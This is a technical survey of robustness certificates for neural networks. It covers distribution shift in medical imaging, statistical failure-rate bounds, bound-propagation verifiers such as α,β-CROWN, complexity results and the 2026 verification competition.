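# Certifying the robustness of large neural networks under distribution shift

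## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a proof, or a guarantee at a stated level of confidence, that a machine-learning model still meets a requirement when its inputs change in a specified way. Most existing certificates are for neural networks that classify images, and most cover small changes to one image at a time. In practice, models often have trouble with distribution shift, a difference between the data they receive in use and the data their developers trained and tested them on. This difference can take almost any form.

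### Classifiers and shifting data

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the network makes few errors on examples with known labels.

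The examples collected to train a network are drawn from a probability distribution P over pairs of input X and label Y, called the training distribution. Developers usually test the finished network on examples they held back from the same collection. An accuracy of 95% on those examples estimates only the network's accuracy on P.

Suppose hospital A has trained a pneumonia classifier on its own X-rays and hospital B installs it. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible differences between training and deployment data by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, but the relation P(Y|X) between input and label stays the same. Hospital B's patients may be older, so their lungs look different, but the probability of pneumonia given a particular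 image is the same at both hospitals.

In label shift, the frequencies of the conditions, P(Y), change, but each condition looks the same as before. This can make a network's alarms less reliable even when the network works exactly as it did. Suppose it detects 90% of pneumonias and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. About 69% of its alarms are correct at hospital A, where one patient in five has pneumonia, but only about 16% are correct at hospital B, where one in fifty has it.

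Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same image should now get a different label. For example, radiologists at hospital B might apply a stricter definition of pneumonia. Butler and colleagues cite a real case in which revised clinical criteria for sepsis changed which patients counted as having it.

A new scanner fits this scheme badly. Butler and colleagues give it a fourth category, in which P(Y) stays the same but the appearance of each condition, P(X|Y), changes. But *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners among the causes of covariate shift. The right remedy depends on the type of shift. If the relation between image and diagnosis has not changed, giving more weight to the training images that resemble hospital B's may help. If the scanner makes healthy tissue look denser, reweighting will not help and the images need to be recalibrated. Butler and colleagues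 say that several of these shifts usually occur together in healthcare.

Some models lose much more performance than others when used at a new institution. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies that tested a model on both its developers' data and outside data. The median loss was about 0.03 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A model for finding neck fractures on CT scans did much worse. It still caught about 85% of fractures, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per hundred patients without a fracture (the reviewers rated that study's patient selection at high risk of bias). The chest X-ray models in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* lost only 0.009 to 0.027 in AUC at other institutions.

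Hospital B cannot tell from figures like these which case it will be. Castro, Walker and Glocker observed in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020) that performance can be arbitrarily poor when no assumption limits how the new data differ. Any guarantee therefore has to specify the changes it covers.

### Measuring robustness and proving it

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a trained model's ability to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in its input. The changes may be accidental, like sensor noise or bad weather, or deliberate. An attacker may search for an alteration, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network return the wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

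Developers usually assess a network's robustness by testing it. For example, they add noise to a thousand X-rays, or run an attack program on them, and count how many the network still gets right. This count is called empirical robustness. It doesn't cover untested inputs, and the history of defences against attack shows how much that can matter. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) recount part of this history in *Position*: developers learned to resist single-step attacks, attackers switched to multi-step attacks, developers countered those with a new defence called defensive distillation, and attackers then broke that too.

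A robustness certificate covers every input in a set, including those no attacker has thought of, rather than only the inputs that have been tried.

### Three forms of certificate

The most familiar form concerns a single input x with correct label y. With F for the classifier, it reads:

F(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier returns the right label y for an input x and for every altered version x′ within distance ε of it. These altered versions make up the perturbation set, and ε is its radius. The proof shows that the margin, which is the score of y minus the highest score of any other label, stays above zero over the whole set.

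The double bars stand for a distance, usually ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and an ℓ2 distance of 1. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both. The two changes are equally large in ℓ2 but differ a hundredfold in ℓ∞, so a radius is meaningful only when the distance is specified.

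Certified accuracy summarizes these single-input proofs as a score for the whole network. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, define it as the fraction of test points for which the classifier provably returns the correct label throughout the ball of radius ε. It equals plain accuracy at radius zero and cannot rise as ε grows. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs as giving a lower bound. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack finds adversarial examples for 200 of those, and a proof succeeds for 600, then between 60% and 70% of the test images are robust. The status of the remaining 100 correctly classified images is unknown.

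A certificate of this form covers only inputs inside the ball. Shifting an X-ray a few pixels sideways makes no difference to a radiologist but can change thousands of pixel values, so the shifted image may lie far outside the ball. Cullen and colleagues note that sets defined by such distances are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. Another patient's X-ray also lies outside the ball and needs its own certificate.

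When a network is in use, nobody knows the correct label y, so a certificate can only establish that F(x′) equals F(x), the label the network gave. Cullen and colleagues stress that this bounds the distance to the nearest change of label and doesn't show whether the label is right. A classifier that labels every image "no pneumonia" would get a certificate of unlimited radius for every patient. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers, but it requires a labelled test set.

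The second form of certificate drops the single input and lets the whole population vary:

R(Q) ≤ C for every distribution Q with d(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here R(Q) is the average loss on data from Q. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, R(Q) is the error rate. The distributions within distance ρ of P form the uncertainty set, and C is an upper bound that depends on ρ and P. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives certificates of this kind. Q is a joint distribution over images and labels, so the certificate can cover older patients, rarer disease and changed definitions at once, provided the combined change stays within ρ.

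This comes closer to answering hospital B's question, but hospital B would still need to know how far its data lie from hospital A's, which the certificate does not provide. The ceiling also applies only to the average, so a network with an error rate of at most 5% could still be wrong for every patient in a group that makes up 5% of patients.

The third form rests on sampling. Let p be the failure rate on some stated distribution, and let p̂ be an upper limit computed from a random sample of it:

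p ≤ p̂, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a certificate for control software that a buyer can run but not inspect. The buyer simulates many episodes with random noise in the sensors and actuators, counts the failures and accepts the software only if the estimated failure rate, p̂, is below the rate the buyer will tolerate. The risk that an unlucky sample makes the software look safer than it is is δ.

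Bounding a network's failure rate from a random sample of inputs works for networks of any size, because it only requires running the model. The guarantee holds only for the stated distribution, so a sample from hospital A gives no guarantee for hospital B. A low failure rate also doesn't protect against an attacker, who searches for inputs that fail.

A certificate can combine these forms. Weber and colleagues' upper bound covers all distributions near P, but when it is computed from a sample, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Certificates for single inputs can also be probabilistic if the method that produces them uses random sampling.

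### From a sample to a bound

The standard tool for turning a count of failures into a guarantee is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose hospital B draws 300 X-rays at random from its own patients and the classifier gets every one right. Its failure rate p need not be zero. If p were 2%, a run of 300 successes would have a probability of about 0.2%, which makes 2% hard to believe. If p were 1%, the probability would be about 4.9%. The bound sits where this probability equals δ. For δ = 0.05:

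(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099

If a network has no failures in 300 independent trials, its failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For any failure-free run of n trials, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n. With k failures in n trials, the bound is the failure rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures equals δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Three failures in 300 trials would give a bound of about 2.6%.

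The 95% describes the procedure. Whatever the true failure rate, at least 95% of the samples one might draw give a bound at or above it. GS and colleagues choose this method over the textbook normal approximation because the approximation is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero, the range that safety claims concern. If a sample contains no failures, for example, the simplest normal interval is a single point at zero.

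Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million. The trials also have to be independent draws from the same distribution. Three hundred X-rays from thirty patients provide less evidence than 300 independent trials, as do 300 images that a developer has already used to tune the network.

### Sound, complete and vacuous

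A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network, for instance that F(x′) = y for every x′ in a perturbation set. It can return a proof, a counterexample, or neither if it runs out of time or its estimates are too coarse. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Verifiers that scale to larger networks are commonly incomplete, so a property they fail to prove may still be true.

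Giving up soundness would defeat the purpose of a certificate, and the scoring of the field's annual contest reflects this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an undecided case earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150.

Software that implements a sound verification method can still give wrong results. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built test networks that they had mathematically proved to be robust and ran five leading verifiers on them. They found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. Rounding is a recurring problem because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers run networks with a limited number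 of digits. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass or fail depending on such numerical details.

Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a program that never proves anything is sound. Many certificates are not useful in practice because their bounds are too loose. A bound is vacuous when it gives no information, like a guarantee that the error rate will not exceed 100%, which is true of every classifier.

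### What remains open

In this subject, a "large" network has millions of parameters, which is the size modern verifiers can handle, according to Troxell and colleagues. Image models can have billions of parameters, such as DINOv3-7B in the chest X-ray comparison above, which has about seven billion. The biggest language models have many more.

The definitions above do not give hospital B a certificate it could rely on for a model of that size, for three reasons. First, a proof needs a defined set of inputs, and nobody can write down the set of all X-rays that another hospital might produce. Second, large networks are hard to verify even when the set is as simple as a small ball around one image, and Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem after seven annual competitions. Third, the field lacks a common measure of robustness. An ℓ2 radius, a distance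 between distributions and a failure rate at 95% confidence are different quantities, so a hospital offered three models, each with a different one of these certificates, would have no agreed way to rank them.

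## Proving robustness layer by layer

The leading verifiers use bound propagation to prove that the margin stays above zero over a whole perturbation set. They start from the limits on the input and compute limits on the values that each layer can take, one layer at a time. The proof succeeds if the lower limit on the margin is above zero.

The methods are easiest to follow for networks whose nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU is called active when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative and becomes zero.

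### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps one lower limit l and one upper limit u for every number in the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear layer y = Wx + b:

l_y = W⁺ l_x + W⁻ u_x + b

u_y = W⁺ u_x + W⁻ l_x + b

Here W⁺ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. An output is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between −3 and 2. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

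This costs about as much as running the network a few times, but the limits can be much too wide. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and two layers without ReLUs:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂,  y₂ = x₁ − x₂,  z = y₁ + y₂

The first layer gives [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, which is correct. Adding the two intervals gives [−4, 4] for z. But z equals 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2]. For z to reach 4, y₁ and y₂ would both have to be 2, and that requires x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval bound is too wide because it limits y₁ and y₂ separately and ignores which values they can take together.

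### Linear bounds

CROWN, the method underlying the verifier that won the 2026 competition, keeps that information by bounding each value with a linear function of the input. It works backwards from the output, rewriting each quantity in terms of the layer before it. In the example, z = y₁ + y₂ becomes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂). The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁, which has a range of exactly [−2, 2] over the input box.

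In a real network, the result is a lower bound on the margin of the form a·x + c, where a has one coefficient per pixel. Over all inputs within ℓ∞ distance ε of an image x₀, the minimum of this bound is a·x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Verifiers apply the method directly to the difference between two labels' scores, because bounding each score separately would lose any cancellation between them.

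The ReLU is the obstacle, since it is not linear. If its input is never negative on the whole perturbation set, it changes nothing and the verifier can drop it. If its input is never positive, its output is always zero. The remaining case is an unstable ReLU, whose input x has a lower limit l below 0 and an upper limit u above 0. CROWN then traps the ReLU between two straight lines:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ between 0 and 1

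The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph between l and u. If l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(x + 1), which is exact at −1 and 3 but gives 0.75 at zero, where the ReLU gives 0. The backward pass uses the lower line where the margin increases with the ReLU's output and the upper line where it decreases.

To draw these lines, the verifier needs the bounds l and u for every unstable ReLU. CROWN computes them by running the same backward calculation from each earlier layer to the input, so deeper networks require more and longer backward passes.

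### Tuning the slopes

The lower line has a free slope λ. For l = −1 and u = 3, a slope of 1 looks best, because it leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. The smallest area does not always give the best bound on the margin. Let p be a ReLU's input, between −1 and 3, and suppose the margin is

0.2 + ReLU(p) − 0.5p

Its true minimum is 0.2, at p = 0, so the network is robust. Replacing ReLU(p) with λp gives 0.2 + (λ − 0.5)p. The lower bound is −0.3 with λ = 1 and −1.3 with λ = 0, so neither choice proves robustness. With λ = 0.5, the p terms cancel and the lower bound is 0.2, which proves that the network is robust.

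α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters, written α, and improves them by gradient ascent, in the same way that training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop after any number of steps without losing soundness. The winning verifier also optimizes the limits for the intermediate layers in this way, as Ladner and colleagues describe, which makes the lines themselves tighter.

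### Splitting into cases

The upper line has no slope to tune. Take the earlier y₁ and y₂, set p = y₁ + 1, which again lies between −1 and 3, and suppose the margin is

3.2 + y₂ − ReLU(p)

The margin's true minimum is 0.2. Interval bounds give 3.2 − 2 − 3 = −1.8. CROWN replaces the ReLU with its upper line, 0.75(p + 1), so the margin's lower bound becomes 1.7 + 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂, whose minimum is −0.3. This is 0.5 below the true minimum because at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where p = 1, the ReLU outputs 1 but the upper line gives 1.5.

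Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem in two. In one half, p is at least 0, so the ReLU outputs p and the margin simplifies to 2.2 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. In the other half, p is at most 0, so the ReLU outputs zero and the margin is 3.2 + x₁ − x₂, which is at least 1.2. Both lower bounds are positive and the two halves cover every input, so the network is robust.

In general, a verifier computes bounds for the whole problem. If the bounds are too loose, it splits on an unstable ReLU and repeats the procedure on every part that remains unproved. Once all the ReLUs in a part are fixed, the network is linear there, and solving a linear program (a standard optimization problem that computers solve efficiently) either proves that part or finds a counterexample. The method is therefore complete, but the number of parts can double with every split.

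The second half of the example also shows what β-CROWN adds. The limit of 1.2 comes from x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, but p is 1 at that point, so it does not belong to this half at all. The verifier could exclude such points by solving a linear program for each part, which is slow. β-CROWN instead adds β·p to the margin, where β is a number of at least zero. Since p is never positive in this half, the addition can only lower the margin, and any lower limit on the sum is also valid for the margin itself. With β = 1 the sum is

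3.2 + x₁ − x₂ + (x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 4.2 + 2x₁

Its minimum is 2.2, the true minimum for this half. Here 1.2 would have been enough. When a verifier has fixed dozens of ReLUs along one branch, ignoring those conditions loosens the bound far more. β-CROWN tunes the multipliers β together with the slopes α. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, the calculation consists of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of parts at once.

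The full program, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps. It tries tuned linear bounds first and splits only when they fail. It also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out combinations of neuron values the separate lines would allow. Its BICCOS component derives these inequalities from implications found during the search. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from solvers for logic puzzles. It records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that cannot occur, then skips every later branch containing them. For control software with only a few inputs, splitting the input box can work better than splitting on ReLUs.

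### Why looseness grows with depth

The interval error in the example came from two layers, and further layers multiply it. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it grows over k layers in proportion to ρᵏ, where ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the weight table with all its minus signs removed. For the table that turned x into y, ρ is 2, so the intervals double in width at every layer, while the true range doubles only every second layer. After ten such layers, the interval limits are ±1,024, but the true values stay within ±32.

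Linear bounds lose precision only at unstable ReLUs, so they pass through these ten layers without error. But losses at unstable ReLUs compound. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at zero, where it equals −lu/(u − l). For a neuron with lower limit l = −1 and upper limit u = 3, this is 0.75. If loose bounds in earlier layers had given l = −2 and u = 6 for the same neuron, the gap would be 1.5. Wider limits also make more ReLUs unstable, since a neuron that is always active may seem able to go below zero. Both effects widen the limits in the next layer.

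An experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how quickly bounds can loosen as layers are added. To save memory, they divided networks between two processors and used intervals in place of CROWN's bounds for some intermediate layers. For a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds differed from ordinary CROWN's by about 4 to 6. With six layers, they differed by 750 to 790. The bounds were still sound, but a margin bound that is off by several hundred is unlikely to prove robustness.

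### Why exact verification is hard

Branch and bound always gives an answer eventually, but it can take a very long time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that splitting on each of n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ subproblems. They tested their verifier on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so a full enumeration would cover 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, so it still proved several properties, for instance that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

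Katz and colleagues also proved that no method is likely to be fast on every network. Their proof starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each with up to three terms, and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. They showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network and a property to verify, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

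A simplified version of the construction needs only one layer of ReLUs. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is fully true and 0 if all three are false. Halfway values could cheat, since setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy every three-term clause. The network therefore subtracts a penalty a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a, which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. For a formula with 100 clauses, the sum of the clause values minus the penalties can never exceed 100, and it reaches 100 only at a setting that makes the whole formula true. Proving that the output always stays below 100 is the same as proving that the formula has no solution.

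3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding a counterexample to a ReLU network's robustness is also NP-complete, so a complete verifier will probably always take impractically long on some inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard even with one hidden layer, a single output and any full-dimensional input region bounded by flat faces.

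An NP-completeness proof concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how long α,β-CROWN will take on a particular X-ray classifier. It also does not apply to incomplete methods like CROWN, which run in polynomial time because they are allowed to finish without an answer.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness leaves open how slow the worst case has to be. For a more precise answer, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It said that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and which also counts the solutions. An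 internal Claude model found its core on October 16 without human input. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a polynomial factor, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where O stands for an unspecified constant factor.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) relies on the hypothesis to show how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so one can answer the question by checking each region in turn. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) time. One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons creates at most about half a million regions with two inputs,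 but up to 167 million with three. Assuming the hypothesis, the paper proves that for any fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to d whatever method is used, and concludes that checking each region is essentially optimal.

That conclusion has lost its support but may still be true, since refuting an assumption does not refute its consequences, and nobody has published a verifier that beats the bound. Froese and colleagues' other hardness results never used the hypothesis. They proved that the problem is NP-hard and, for networks with one hidden layer, W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. W[1]-hardness means that there is probably no algorithm whose running time is some function of d times a fixed power of the network's size, so even a network with few inputs can be slow to verify. Ruling out such an algorithm requires a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026),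 in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses that assumption to recover many bounds that had relied on the old hypothesis.

A different assumption may also restore the exact bound. Molter describes a proposal by Stefan Szeider to assume directly that no algorithm solves a certain problem about cliques much faster than the known one. A clique is a group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. The assumption would again imply that finding a clique of size k takes time with an exponent proportional to k. Froese and colleagues' proof starts from a clique problem and produces a neural network whose number of inputs is proportional to k, so their bound should follow from the new assumption too.

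A weaker form of the old hypothesis also remains plausible. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(L^0.99) for formulas of length L. The new algorithms are not nearly fast enough to contradict it. The paper also shows that the bound carries over to any problem into which 3-SAT translates compactly. The translation into the network above is compact, since it needs about one ReLU per clause and per variable. Under this hypothesis, worst-case verification time therefore remains very nearly exponential, and no complete verifier can handle every network with k ReLUs in time 2^(k^0.99), even with an extra polynomial factor.

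The refutation does not make verifiers faster either. Katz and colleagues' proof turns formulas into networks, but a verifier using the new algorithm would have to turn networks into formulas with few variables. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that the algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle for several graph problems whose natural encodings need about n log n variables, where n is the number of points in the graph. Networks look even worse, because a layer with k inputs and k ReLUs has k² weights, and a direct encoding needs variables for the digits of every product. Trying all 2^k combinations of active and inactive ReLUs would then be faster than running the new algorithm on the formula.

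Even for 3-SAT, the gain appears only at sizes no computer will reach. With base-2 logarithms, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a million variables, before counting the constant factor. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's settings that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

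## Why these proofs stop short of large networks

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and the winning program settled all 18 tasks that involved it. On vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, the same program settled only 123 of 200 tasks. Size is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a network. The network's structure, its training and the number of inputs allowed to vary matter at least as much.

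### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit, usually a few minutes or less. The organizers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Related tasks are grouped into benchmarks. On each benchmark, the best verifier gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so a perfect score was 2,400.

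α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the track's 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had also placed it first the year before.

A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, 465 more than the third-placed tool, PyRAT, and gave no incorrect answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months.

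Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, entered a deliberately simple program called SuperSimple. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither succeeds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs therefore depended on further steps, chiefly branch and bound.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The networks in the competition differ widely in size, and the larger ones were not always harder:

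| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16, a photo classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
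| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are collections of small photographs. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the last three benchmarks exclude images on which plain CROWN could prove robustness.

The number of inputs explains much of the pattern. With two inputs, a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces and tightly bound the network's output on each one, however many parameters the network has. With 3,072 inputs, halving the range of each input once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Some of the VGG16 tasks were also easier than the network's size suggests, because they changed only one pixel.

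A larger radius can make more ReLUs unstable. Suppose a ReLU's input is 0.5 for the original image and can move by up to 100ε in either direction. At a radius of 1/255, the input stays above 0.1, so the ReLU is always active and the verifier can drop it. At 2/255, the input can fall to about −0.28, and the verifier needs the two approximating lines.

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in difficulty. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable while its outputs stay the same. One way to do this uses a value p that always lies between 1 and 3. It can be rewritten as

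p = 2 + ReLU(p − 2) − ReLU(2 − p)

Both of the new ReLUs are unstable. At p = 2, linear bounds on the right-hand side allow any value from 1.5 to 2.5, although the true value is 2. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 tasks, but NeuralSAT solved 108 and a newer tool, Bright, solved only 82.

### Training networks to be provable

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, which is called certified training. In its simplest form, the training program computes interval limits on every label's score over the whole perturbation set. It then adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, when its score is at its lower limit and all other labels' scores are at their upper limits.

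Training with interval limits favours networks whose intervals stay narrow, such as one that computes 2x₁ directly rather than as (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂). But the limits are so loose that training also penalizes many robust networks, which tends to lower accuracy. MTL-IBP reduces this problem by combining the worst-case penalty with an ordinary penalty for errors on attacked images.

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

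| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

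In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks remained unsolved. At 1,000 seconds each, those failures alone account for about 35 days of running time.

The unsolved tasks can make it impossible to say which network is more robust. For the first network in the table, between 66.04% and 72.62% of test images are robust, depending on how the unsolved tasks would turn out. For the wider one, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust.

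Few tasks went unsolved on the networks trained for a radius of 8/255. Training for a larger radius constrains a network more, which makes proofs easier, but the standard CNN-7 was 26 percentage points less accurate at 8/255 than at 2/255. Even a radius of 8/255 allows only a faint change, about 3% of the full brightness range.

Kaulen chose 60 of these tasks, deliberately including many hard ones, for a competition benchmark called "Challenging Certified Training". α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

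### Running out of memory

Bound propagation runs on graphics processors, which are fast but have limited memory. The one with the most memory in the competition had 24 GB. CROWN has to store the network's weights along with the coefficients it carries backwards from the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single wide layer whose weights take up 4 GB.

Their first attempt to spread this load divided each layer's calculation between two processors. It cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on each, but its bounds loosened by several hundred in a six-layer network. Their second attempt divided only the storage. Each processor kept half of the weights, and the two assembled one complete layer at a time, used it and deleted the copy. The bounds were identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks.

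This saving disappears once the verifier starts splitting, because it tunes separate slopes α for every subproblem and works on thousands of subproblems at once. For the six-layer digit classifier, the slopes take up about 1.5 GB, while the weights take up only about 1.5 MB. With 4,096 subproblems in a batch, a single processor needed 1,537 MB, and when two processors shared the weights, each needed 1,541 MB.

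A smaller batch needs less memory but slows the search. Processing 512 subproblems at a time cut peak memory to 212 MB, but ten rounds covered only 6,236 subproblems instead of 49,888. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes among processors next, but they have not yet tried it.

### Attention

Today's language models and many image models use the transformer architecture. Its main component is attention, which combines information from different words of a text or different patches of an image. At each position, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It scores how relevant position B is to position A by multiplying each number in A's query by the matching number in B's key and adding the products. A function called softmax then converts A's scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing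 each result by their total. The output at A is the weighted average of the values at all positions.

Attention is difficult for verifiers because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a linear layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. The product is not linear, so the verifier has to enclose it between two planes. An earlier method by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues uses fixed planes. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the planes adjustable, much as α-CROWN does with slopes.

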